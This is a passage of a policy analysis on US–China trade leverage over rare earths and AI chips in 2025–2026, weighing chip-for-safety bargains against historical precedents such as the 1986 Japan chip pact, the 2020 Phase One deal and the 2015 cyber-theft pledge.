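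On the day it matched Trump's 34 per cent tariff, Beijing began to require licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. Chinese exporters had to tell their government who would use each shipment and for what, and officials approved few applications in the first weeks. Magnet shipments to the United States fell to 46 tonnes in May, 93 per cent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that month because it had run short of magnets.

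Washington had also tightened its chip controls in April by requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell, while Chinese AI companies went on using the chips they already had. China's restrictions hurt within weeks because car factories need new magnets every day. American restrictions mostly slow growth over months or years, since a data centre can run for years on the chips it has installed.

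The two sides met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. Washington agreed to cut its new tariffs to 30 per cent for 90 days, and Beijing to cut its own to 10 per cent. Beijing also promised to suspend the other measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April, which American officials understood to include the limits on rare earths. When licences to export rare earths remained scarce, Washington restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese plants turn into plastics.

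The negotiators agreed in London in June to undo these moves. Beijing promised to approve licences faster, and Washington lifted its new restrictions on software, engine parts and ethane within about a month. Chinese magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tonnes in June. But Beijing kept the licensing system, so it could slow supply again whenever it chose.

In July the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would license the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Other officials defended the decision by arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Lutnick's explanation matters more for later bargaining. American officials had long maintained that export controls protected national security and were not negotiable, and he had now said publicly that Washington had relaxed one in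 exchange for magnets.

### October 2025 and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. Thousands of Chinese subsidiaries risked losing access to American technology.

Beijing replied on 9 October with much broader controls on rare earths. They would have required a licence for products containing more than 0.1 per cent rare earths, or made with Chinese production technology, according to *Trump and Xi Broker Trade Truce, Suspending Escalation Until November 2026*. Most of the new rules were due to start on 1 December and would have applied to foreign companies too. A South Korean chipmaker, for instance, might have needed Beijing's permission to sell to an American customer. Washington has long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

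American share prices fell by more than 2 per cent on the day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff from 1 November. Neither government had yet carried out its biggest threat, but a smaller dispute was already stopping factories. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, and Beijing had blocked exports from the company's plant in China. Within weeks Honda cut production in North America.

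Trump and Xi settled the main dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025) reports that, in the central exchange, China paused its new controls while the United States, by Beijing's account, rolled back its expanded restrictions on Chinese companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives a fuller list of terms. Washington would suspend the ownership rule for a year and cut its fentanyl tariffs by ten percentage points. Beijing would buy soybeans, let Nexperia's Chinese plant export again and drop its investigations of American chip companies. The average American tariff on Chinese goods fell from 57 to 47 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

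The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* judged that the deal mostly returned the two countries to where they had been before September. Washington gave up a rule it had described as closing a serious loophole, and in return Beijing withdrew a measure that had not existed three weeks earlier. Beijing also gained a lower tariff. It made promises on fentanyl and soybeans in exchange, but its bargaining position had clearly improved since April.

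The two governments disagreed about how much Beijing had conceded. The White House said China would issue general licences that in effect removed every control it had imposed on critical minerals since 2023. Beijing announced only that it was suspending the October measures, and it kept its April licensing system.

### Chips that China would not buy

In December 2025 Trump went further than the Busan deal required and said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 has more than six times the rated performance of the H20, but is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules that capped sales to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers and set the US government's share of the proceeds at 25 per cent.

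Nvidia had reportedly shipped no chips to China by late May 2026, although the Commerce Department had licensed sales to some Chinese companies, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. The reason was that the Chinese Communist Party had restricted purchases. Later sales were small.

Chinese AI companies wanted more computing power. They were renting American chips in other countries, and smugglers were still bringing chips into China. Beijing's restrictions therefore hurt its own AI laboratories as well as Nvidia, but they helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which need customers to improve. Beijing had already told state-funded data centres in late 2025 to remove foreign AI chips. It may also have hoped that refusing the H200 would lead to an offer of something better.

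Whatever the motive, the episode suggests that Washington has less leverage than is commonly assumed, because threatening to withhold a chip works only if China wants to buy it. Beijing seems willing to go without older chips for now to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

The truce also affected decisions unrelated to chips. In the same month that Trump approved the H200, his administration paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. CSIS attributes the pause to officials' concern that sanctions would damage the trade deal. This is one of the clearest examples of dependence restraining a government, although it restrained the American response to the hacking rather than the hacking itself.

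### The Board of Trade and a shorter truce

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including most of his new tariffs on China. The ruling benefited American importers and required no concessions from Beijing. At the Beijing summit in May, the two sides seemed to settle how Washington could restore the tariffs, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. Beijing was treating the truce as an upper limit on tariffs. It said it hoped the United States would keep to the October 2025 levels and then go lower, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

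The leaders also created a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). The board is unlikely to deal with advanced chips, which are among the most sensitive goods the two countries trade. Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls at the summit.

Rare earths were still a problem. The White House said China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about its restrictions on processing equipment. Six months earlier it had said that China was in effect removing its controls. Beijing replied that its controls were lawful and that it considered applications for civilian use, so American arms manufacturers could expect little help. Yttrium is a particular concern for them because it is used in the coatings that protect jet engines from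 heat.

In a less noticed part of the May deal, China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and, according to Beijing, the United States guaranteed it enough engines and parts in return. The White House did not mention engines. Washington had stopped sales of engine parts for a few weeks in 2025, and Beijing evidently wanted protection against a repeat.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. In September the two governments extended it by two months and agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). That sum is about a tenth of US imports from China in 2025. Trump had predicted after the Busan summit that the rare-earth deal would be "very routinely extended", but the first extension was much shorter than the original one-year term. A short truce keeps both governments talking and gives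 companies little reason to stop looking for other suppliers.

The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video, and planned a working group on agriculture. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was fairly simple to advance compared with AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. Progress on farm trade might do so, but it would not show whether either government would give up something it considers important to its security.

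### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three days after the board's meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Until then, a Chinese laboratory that could not buy the latest Nvidia chips could pay a data centre in Malaysia to train a model on them.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which the department calculates by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.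 Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports, and the rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

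The rule will probably hurt data-centre owners in South-East Asia and their supplier Nvidia first, and Chinese laboratories later. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. That is more than five weeks after the trade truce expires. The leaders can bargain over how strictly Washington grants the licences in Miami in December, before most Chinese users lose access.

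China's Commerce Ministry protested on 17 November. It said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In Congress, Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

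The truce had affected how Washington handled chip restrictions before the rule was issued. The week before, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department then announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, also heads the department that helped write the newest limit on China's access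 to chips.

### Restraint, bargaining power and escape

Dependence has restrained both governments a little, usually by delaying what they wanted to do. Washington suspended its ownership rule, paused the Salt Typhoon sanctions and may have held back on Megaspeed. Beijing suspended its October controls before foreign companies had to comply with most of them. But the November rule suggests that Washington will accept some risk to the truce when it considers a loophole serious enough, particularly under pressure from Congress.

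Economic dependence has given both governments bargaining power more than it has restrained them. Each got the other to withdraw a measure by cutting off supplies or threatening to. Beijing has probably gained more. It got the H20 licence, the suspension of the ownership rule and lower tariffs, while Washington mostly regained the access to minerals it had before April 2025.

The evidence so far also fits another reading, that China's leverage works against recent or marginal American restrictions but not against the ones that limit China's frontier AI. Washington kept its most important controls throughout. It never offered Blackwell chips or the most advanced chipmaking tools, and it tightened its rules in November 2026 without any immediate loss of rare earths. However, Beijing has not yet had to decide what to do when the truce expires.

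### How long the leverage will last

Both governments reacted to the first cut-offs by spending heavily on replacements. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a ten-year minimum price of nearly twice the market price at the time. MP plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028 and raise its total magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. China makes well over 200,000 tonnes, but a cut-off would hurt the United States much less if it could make enough for its weapons and its most exposed industries.

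Washington has also promised billions of dollars for mining and processing projects with Australia, and in February 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals. From 1 January 2027, American law bars the Pentagon from buying most weapons with magnets that contain rare earths mined or refined in China, unless officials grant an exception.

The heavier rare earths will take longest to replace. Magnets need small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to keep working at high temperatures, and MP's mine contains little of either. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia only in May 2025.

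Japan's experience suggests that the United States is unlikely to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths quickly. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a collision at sea. The Japanese government then invested in Lynas, built stockpiles and helped manufacturers use less of the metals. More than a decade later, Japan still bought about 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 per cent. Prices collapsed after 2011, and the previous owner of the American mine went bankrupt in 2015. The Pentagon's price guarantee is meant to protect the mine from another collapse in prices, so the American effort has a better chance than those of the 2010s.

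China has a harder technical problem and is working on it with at least as much determination. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, but that it had not yet made a working chip. The government hoped it would do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters also reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Huawei still has trouble getting enough advanced memory, and much of its earlier output depended on chips that TSMC had made for a Chinese customer that concealed Huawei's involvement.

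Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that export controls speed up China's effort to replace foreign chips and deprive American companies of a huge market. China's recent behaviour partly supports him, because Beijing favoured domestic chips more strongly after Washington cut off foreign ones. But China had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2014, long before the main controls, and it turned down the H200 when Washington offered it. Selling China more chips might slow this effort a little, but is unlikely to persuade Beijing to abandon it.

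Each country will probably keep serious leverage over the other until about 2028, and some of it into the 2030s. American leverage may last longer, because the chemistry of refining rare earths is well understood and the main obstacle is cost, whereas only ASML has ever made a commercial version of its best machine. If so, the next two or three years are when both sides have the most to lose from a rupture. After that, the United States may worry less about magnets while China still cannot make enough chips, and an agreement that relied on the threat of a mutual cut-off would restrain the United States less than China.

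### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

In September 2026 the two governments kept chip controls out of their talks on the incident channel. Xi wanted looser controls, but he agreed to the channel without getting them. Beijing gives up little by accepting a warning line, so the agreement does not show whether it would accept limits on its AI development without concessions in return.

The argument for a trade starts from that difference. Chips are what Beijing has asked for most consistently, and it would want something in return for a promise that constrains its laboratories. Washington has already relaxed chip controls in exchange for magnets, and got a few months of normal supply. Supporters can say that if Washington is going to sell chips to China anyway, it should at least get something for American safety. The sale could also carry conditions that make an agreement easier to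 verify, such as requiring buyers to install the chips in registered data centres and use hardware that reports its location.

Opponents say that the exchange is unequal because Beijing could break its promise in a day and keep the chips. If Washington sold China 500,000 H200s in return for a commitment to test models before release, the sale would increase China's compute by about a quarter, by Epoch AI's estimates, since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. The chips would also let Chinese laboratories build more capable models, which are the ones that most need testing.

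Before the Washington summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) similarly urged Trump to keep American leverage over technology instead of trading it for "tactical stability". If Beijing learns that it can get chips in exchange for safety promises, it also has a reason to withhold precautions it might otherwise have taken in its own interest. This helps explain Singer's objection to such a trade, since he thinks China has its own reasons to test for extreme risks. After the H200, it is also unclear whether Beijing would accept the chips Washington is willing to offer.

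Selling the chips in instalments would solve part of the problem. If Washington delivered the 500,000 chips in ten equal batches, Beijing would still have 400,000 to lose after the second delivery, but only 50,000 after the ninth. Washington would therefore need to keep offering newer chips for as long as it wanted the promise to last.

Rented compute would be better to trade than chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once. The November rule gives Washington a way to make such a trade, since the Commerce Department must now decide which data centres may provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It could license one in Malaysia on the condition that its Chinese customers let outside experts test their models before publishing the weights. The drawback is that Beijing would recognise the leverage this gives Washington. China has spent years trying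 to reduce its dependence on chips that the United States can withhold, and a laboratory that rents chips can lose access even faster than one that buys them.

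## Trade settlements with Japan in 1986 and China in 2020

The United States could offer chips or rented compute in exchange for a promise, but it has more often threatened to restrict access to its market. It has twice used that threat to get promises about conduct that both sides could measure. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling memory chips too cheaply and to help foreign companies win a fifth of its chip market. In 2020 China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Japan eventually did most of what the United States wanted, while China missed its target by a wide margin.

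### The complaint about memory chips

Japanese companies entered the memory chip market in the late 1970s and soon led it. When computer sales slowed in 1985, prices collapsed. The price of one common chip fell from $31 to $3 in about 15 months, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996). Nearly every American producer stopped making the main type of memory chip, and only Texas Instruments and Micron went on selling it to other companies.

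The American chip industry made two complaints. In June 1985 its trade association petitioned the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The association pointed out that American companies made 83 per cent of sales at home and 55 per cent in Europe, but only 11 per cent in Japan.

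Micron and other companies also accused Japanese producers of dumping. Dumping means charging less abroad than at home or, if the home price is itself below cost, charging less than the exporter's estimated costs plus a normal profit. The Commerce Department opened another case without a company's complaint, which it had never done before. It calculated that the fair price of some Japanese chips was up to 188 per cent above what Americans were paying.

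The evidence for both complaints was weak. Only one Japanese company supplied profit figures that officials could check, and it had earned more than the 8 per cent that American law treated as normal. Japan's share of the American market for the main type of memory chip had fallen from 29 per cent in 1983 to 13.5 per cent in 1985, and government staff attributed three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue in 1985 to weak demand. The American industry also could not name a current Japanese rule that kept its chips out. But Japanese exporters faced heavy duties unless their government settled. An American negotiator also warned Tokyo that the cabinet in Washington was ready to retaliate, though Irwin thinks he was probably bluffing.

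### Price floors and a secret letter

The two governments settled shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986. Each Japanese company agreed to report its sales and costs to the Commerce Department, which used them to set a minimum price for that company every quarter. Japan also agreed to monitor the prices of chips sold in other countries. American chipmakers had insisted on this because they competed with Japanese companies there too.

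In a secret letter, Japan's government recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would grow to "at least slightly above 20 percent" in five years. The government added that it "considers that this can be realized". American officials read this as a commitment and Japanese officials as a forecast.

Keeping the terms secret let the US and Japanese governments deny that they had divided up a market, but it helped Japan more, because Washington could not publish the terms it accused Japan of breaking. Bessent's account of the military AI pledge made in Shenzhen has a similar weakness, because nobody has published the pledge's wording.

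### The tariffs of 1987

The price floors quickly affected American buyers, and by late September 1986 the price of one common memory chip had almost doubled in the United States. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia and smuggled them in from Canada and Mexico. A car boot could hold 25,000 of them.

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could delay companies' export licences but had no legal power to make them cut production. Cheap chip sales outside the United States continued. American intelligence officers lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling chips in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose only from 8.5 per cent before the agreement to 8.6 per cent in the second half of 1986.

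On 17 April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $135 million to dumping and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. They chose products that the big Japanese chipmakers sold but that Americans could mostly buy from other suppliers.

The dumping soon stopped, and Reagan lifted that part of the tariffs in two steps by November. Irwin mentions reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased with the tariffs, because companies that had ignored the ministry now had a reason to obey it.

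Foreign companies' market share rose much more slowly, reaching only 13.4 per cent in early 1991, a few months before the five years ended. The two governments then signed a new agreement that dropped the price floors, moved the 20 per cent figure into the public text and extended the deadline to the end of 1992. They also stated that the figure was not a guarantee. In return, Washington removed the remaining tariffs. The foreign share reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992 and fell to about 18 per cent by mid-1993.

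Japan met the target a year late, about 18 months after the last tariff ended. American companies had expanded in Japan, and MITI had kept pressing Japanese manufacturers about their purchasing plans. Fear of new tariffs may also have helped, since the American industry was still demanding action in March 1992.

The two promises produced different results partly because MITI controlled exports but not what manufacturers bought. It could hold up a shipment within days but could not quickly make a television company design its products around foreign chips. Similarly, Beijing could probably stop a laboratory from publishing a model's weights much faster than it could make the laboratory test its models well.

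### Who gained from the agreement

Supporters pointed to the growth in sales. American companies had complained for years that Japan promised open markets but bought nothing, and a numerical target gave them a specific commitment to hold Japan to. By 1993 the American chip industry was thriving, and officials in Bill Clinton's administration wanted similar targets for other industries. The two remaining American sellers of memory chips did particularly well. Sales at one of them, Micron, grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

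But no American company returned to the memory-chip business, which several had left just before the agreement. A group of companies planned a joint factory but gave up in January 1990 for lack of money. The American industry recovered mainly through products that the price floors did not cover, especially microprocessors such as Intel's.

Computer makers paid more for memory. The price of one chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when prices would normally have fallen. Strong demand was the main cause, but Japanese production cuts made the shortage worse. By one estimate, Japanese companies earned $1.2 billion in 1988 from one type of chip. Higher prices also helped Samsung and other South Korean companies enter the market. Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) also links the restrictions on Japanese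 sales to higher prices and a change in the industry.

Irwin reports a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chipmakers gained $260 million, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion. If these figures are even roughly right, Americans lost far more from the price floors than they gained. The market-share target is easier to defend, though it is hard to know how many of the extra sales American companies would have made anyway.

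The agreement also affected countries that had not signed it. The European Community complained that Japan was raising chip prices in Europe to satisfy Washington. In 1988 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that then governed world trade, ruled against Japan's monitoring of those prices, and Japan said it would stop. Other countries could raise similar objections to a US–China agreement on AI if it restricted what they could buy.

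### An ally under American protection

Japan was in a poor position to resist. It relied on American troops and nuclear weapons for protection against the Soviet Union and had no other protector. In 1986 the United States bought more than a third of Japan's exports. When Reagan imposed the tariffs, Japan did not impose any in return.

The alliance also made Washington slower to threaten Japan. In 1982 the State Department and the National Security Council would not let negotiators even hint at retaliation, and the talks that year achieved little. When the administration later threatened tariffs, neither side expected the trade dispute to become military.

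China has no such reason to give way. The United States bought about 15 per cent of China's exports in 2024, and China answered American tariffs with its own in 2018 and 2025. The Japanese case is therefore better evidence of what tariffs can achieve under favourable conditions than of what they would achieve against China.

### The promise to buy $200 billion more

Trump's first trade war with China began with another Section 301 investigation. In 2018 USTR concluded that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology and stole trade secrets through hacking. The United States imposed tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods, and China imposed tariffs on $110 billion of American trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). The two governments signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020.

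USTR's *Economic and Trade Agreement* states that China "shall ensure" that its purchases over 2020 and 2021 exceed the 2017 level by at least $200 billion. This was a binding obligation, unlike the "expectation" in the Japanese letter. It was limited to a long list of services and a list of products that made up 73 per cent of American goods exports to China in 2017.

Chad Bown (2022) compared the targets with trade data in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, a tally for the Peterson Institute, a Washington research centre. China had to buy $502.4 billion of US exports over the two years, including the amount it had already been buying. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent, which was $13.6 billion less than if it had continued at the 2017 level.

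| Category | Promised increase over two years | Share of full commitment met | Approximate shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% | $86 billion |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% | $72 billion |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% | $43 billion |
| Farm products | $32.0 billion | 83% | $13 billion |

The shortfalls in the last column follow from Bown's percentages and each category's share of trade in 2017.

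### A dispute procedure without a judge

If Washington believed China was breaking the agreement, it could send a confidential complaint to an office in the Chinese government. Officials had 21 days to settle it, and their deputy ministers had until day 45. The US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier would then meet within 30 days of a request. If they also failed to settle the complaint, and further consultations did not produce a joint response, Washington could suspend one of its own obligations or take another "proportionate" measure, such as a tariff.

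China could not retaliate if it considered the measure to have been taken in good faith. If it thought the United States had acted in bad faith, its only remedy was to leave the agreement. The same rules applied to the United States when China brought a complaint.

Under the 2020 agreement with China, no neutral body decided whether either side had breached the terms. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), a commentary written when the governments released the text, doubts that the dispute procedure added anything, because Trump was already imposing tariffs whenever Chinese practices displeased him. Without an impartial ruling, Beijing had little reason to treat a tariff imposed under the agreement differently from those earlier ones.

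An arbitrator could have done little to settle the dispute over China's shortfall in purchases, though one could have helped with some other disputes. Both governments published trade figures, and the shortfall was too large to be explained by differences between them. It was harder to determine whether China had an excuse. If an unforeseeable event delayed compliance, the agreement required only that the two sides consult. It also called for China to buy at market prices and on "commercial considerations", which conflicts with a fixed quota whenever another country's soybeans are cheaper.

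Neither Trump in his first term nor Biden raised tariffs over the missed purchases. USTR did not open an investigation until 24 October 2025, almost four years after the deadline and six days before the Busan truce. Its notice, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation*, refers to China's "apparent failure to comply". China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge in February 2026 and told Washington not to "shift blame" (Wang 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). USTR does not appear to have announced a finding.

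### Why China bought so little

The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the fall in services. Tourism and business travel, which had made up more than half of American services exports to China, fell by 90 per cent in 2020. But services account for only about a third of the total shortfall. Even if China had met the services target in full, it would have bought only about 72 per cent of the total it promised.

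The pandemic is a weaker excuse for the shortfall in goods. China's total imports of goods were flat in 2020 and rose 31 per cent in 2021, so Chinese companies were still buying abroad, but often from countries other than the United States. Some American exports, including medical supplies, even benefited from the pandemic.

The targets were also "totally unrealistic from the start", as Bown told Fortune in 2020. China had to buy about 80 per cent more in 2021 than in 2017, and the trade war had pushed purchases below the 2017 level before the agreement began. In January 2020 American energy companies warned the Trump administration that they lacked the capacity to supply what China was supposed to buy. Energy exports more than doubled but reached only 37 per cent of the commitment.

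Aircraft sales reached 18 per cent of the target, largely because regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. Carmakers such as Tesla and BMW had moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States to avoid Chinese tariffs, and they did not move it back when China lifted the tariffs.

Weak enforcement explains the lack of a penalty better than it explains the missed target. Tariffs could not have got gas terminals built or airports reopened in a few months. A credible penalty might have made more difference to purchases of farm goods, because the American supply existed and Chinese state companies do much of the buying. Soybean sales recovered to their earlier level but fell more than 30 per cent short of the target. The Congressional Research Service attributes part of the overall shortfall to China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy, which suggests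 that China was also unwilling to depend more on the United States.

Unrealistic purchase targets probably did the most damage to the 2020 deal with China, followed by the pandemic. The targets also weakened enforcement, because Washington could hardly punish China severely for failing to buy gas that American companies could not deliver.

Phase One stopped the tariffs from rising, and China removed some barriers to American farm exports. But the purchases drew attention away from the practices that had started the dispute. China denied having forced companies to transfer technology, but promised not to do so. Compliance with that promise was harder to measure than soybean shipments, and the two sides left most questions about Chinese subsidies for later talks. Negotiators on AI could make the same mistake if they chose a limit because it was easy to count and left out the behaviour that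 worried them.

### Counting soybeans and counting compute

Officials checking the two trade agreements had a great advantage, because another party usually had a record of the same sale.

| Promise | What officials had to count | Who would have the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese price floors | Each company's costs and prices | The company, its customers and the Commerce Department |
| Japanese market share | Foreign companies' share of chip sales | Foreign sellers and Japanese buyers |
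| Chinese purchases | Dollar value of listed exports | Both governments |
| A cap on AI training | Operations used in each training run | The laboratory and whoever runs its data centre |
| A rule on testing models | Tests, results and whether the lab acted on them | The laboratory and any outside testers |

An American chip company knew whether it had sold anything in Japan, but a training run in a Chinese data centre might not be visible to any American company. Customs records would not reveal it either, because they do not show how imported chips are used.

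China also had good reason to publicise its purchases, whereas a country that breaks a cap on AI training wants to hide it. Beijing could prove that it had bought soybeans with a receipt, but to prove that no laboratory had exceeded a cap, it would have to account for all its large data centres. The closest parallel to hidden training in the trade cases is Japan's sale of cheap chips in third countries, which Washington exposed by sending intelligence officers to buy them.

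Even simple numerical targets caused problems. Some large Japanese companies made chips for their own use. The American industry counted these chips as part of the Japanese market but left out such chips when measuring its own. If it had left them out in both cases, foreign companies would already have had nearly 20 per cent of the Japanese market in the mid-1980s. China's target was in dollars, so inflation made it easier to meet. American chip exports to China also rose partly because Chinese companies feared being cut off and stockpiled chips before new American export controls, and these purchases counted as compliance.

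The choice of what to count also changes behaviour. American exports covered by the Phase One targets did better than those that were not. If an AI agreement capped only the largest training runs, laboratories could put more compute into smaller ones or into running finished models.

A missed purchase is also easier to remedy than a forbidden training run. China could have bought more soybeans the following year, and Washington could have set a tariff roughly equal to the lost sales, as it did with Japan. A laboratory cannot easily undo the training of a dangerous model, and nobody knows how large a tariff would be proportionate.

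### What the tariff threats achieved

Tariff threats got Japan and China to sign trade agreements but were much less reliable at getting either country to do what it had promised. It took actual tariffs to get Japan to control its chip prices, and their effect on market share was slower and less certain. The 2020 Phase One agreement did not get China to buy more than before.

One reason is that Washington kept most of its tariffs on China after the agreement. It had lifted the part of its 1987 tariffs on Japan that concerned dumping once Japan complied, and the larger part, over market share, when Japan signed the 1991 agreement. China had no promise that buying more would end the tariffs it already faced, so it had little reason to change its conduct. In October 2026 USTR continued some of those first-term tariffs, on about $50 billion of Chinese goods, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps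 China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*.

The same problem could affect an agreement on AI. In November 2026 USTR (2026) ruled that excess industrial capacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. The Star reported in *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that China is among those now facing additional duties of 15 to 20 per cent. Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response. Ma (2026) reports in *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries’ leaders* that Chinese experts thought Washington wanted to show it still had leverage after the Supreme Court struck down most of its tariffs in February. If the new duties take effect because of excess capacity, Washington will have less left to threaten China with in talks on AI.

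It might not have the legal power either. The Supreme Court's ruling removed the quickest way for a president to impose tariffs, and Section 301 requires an investigation and harm to American commerce. A dangerous training run in China might not cause that harm until it was too late. Congress could pass a law that imposes tariffs for breaches of an AI agreement and ends them once China complies. This would make the threat more credible, but officials would still have to discover the breach.

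## The 2015 agreement against commercial cyber theft

Detecting a breach was also the main difficulty with the promise that President Barack Obama and Xi made in Washington on 25 September 2015. They said that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets to benefit its own firms. The promise is the closest precedent for an informal US–China promise on AI, because it concerned a technology whose use outsiders can rarely observe. American security companies detected far fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, but the decline had begun more than a year before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing Beijing of breaking it.

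### Indictments and a threat of sanctions

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers, many of them soldiers, were stealing designs and business plans from Western companies. An independent commission put American losses from intellectual property theft at more than $300 billion a year and blamed China for 50 to 80 per cent of the theft, according to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*. Such estimates are rough, and this one includes theft by means other than hacking.

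In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced years of hacking to a unit of the Chinese army. Obama prepared to confront Xi about the hacking at their summit in California that June. But Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just begun leaking documents about American spying, and Beijing could call the complaint hypocritical.

In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing secrets from Westinghouse, US Steel and other companies. It had never before charged a foreign government's personnel with this kind of crime. China was not going to hand the officers over, so the indictment did little to them beyond restricting their travel.

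In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and firms involved in serious hacking, including companies that used the stolen secrets. By late August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Xi was due in Washington the following week. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate, and Segal and Laskai think it did so because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit.

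Unlike many tariffs, the threat came with a deadline that mattered to Xi personally and a punishment that Washington could withhold if he agreed. Obama withheld it but kept it available. Standing beside Xi, he asked, "are words followed by actions?" (Lincoln Daily News, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

### What the promise covered

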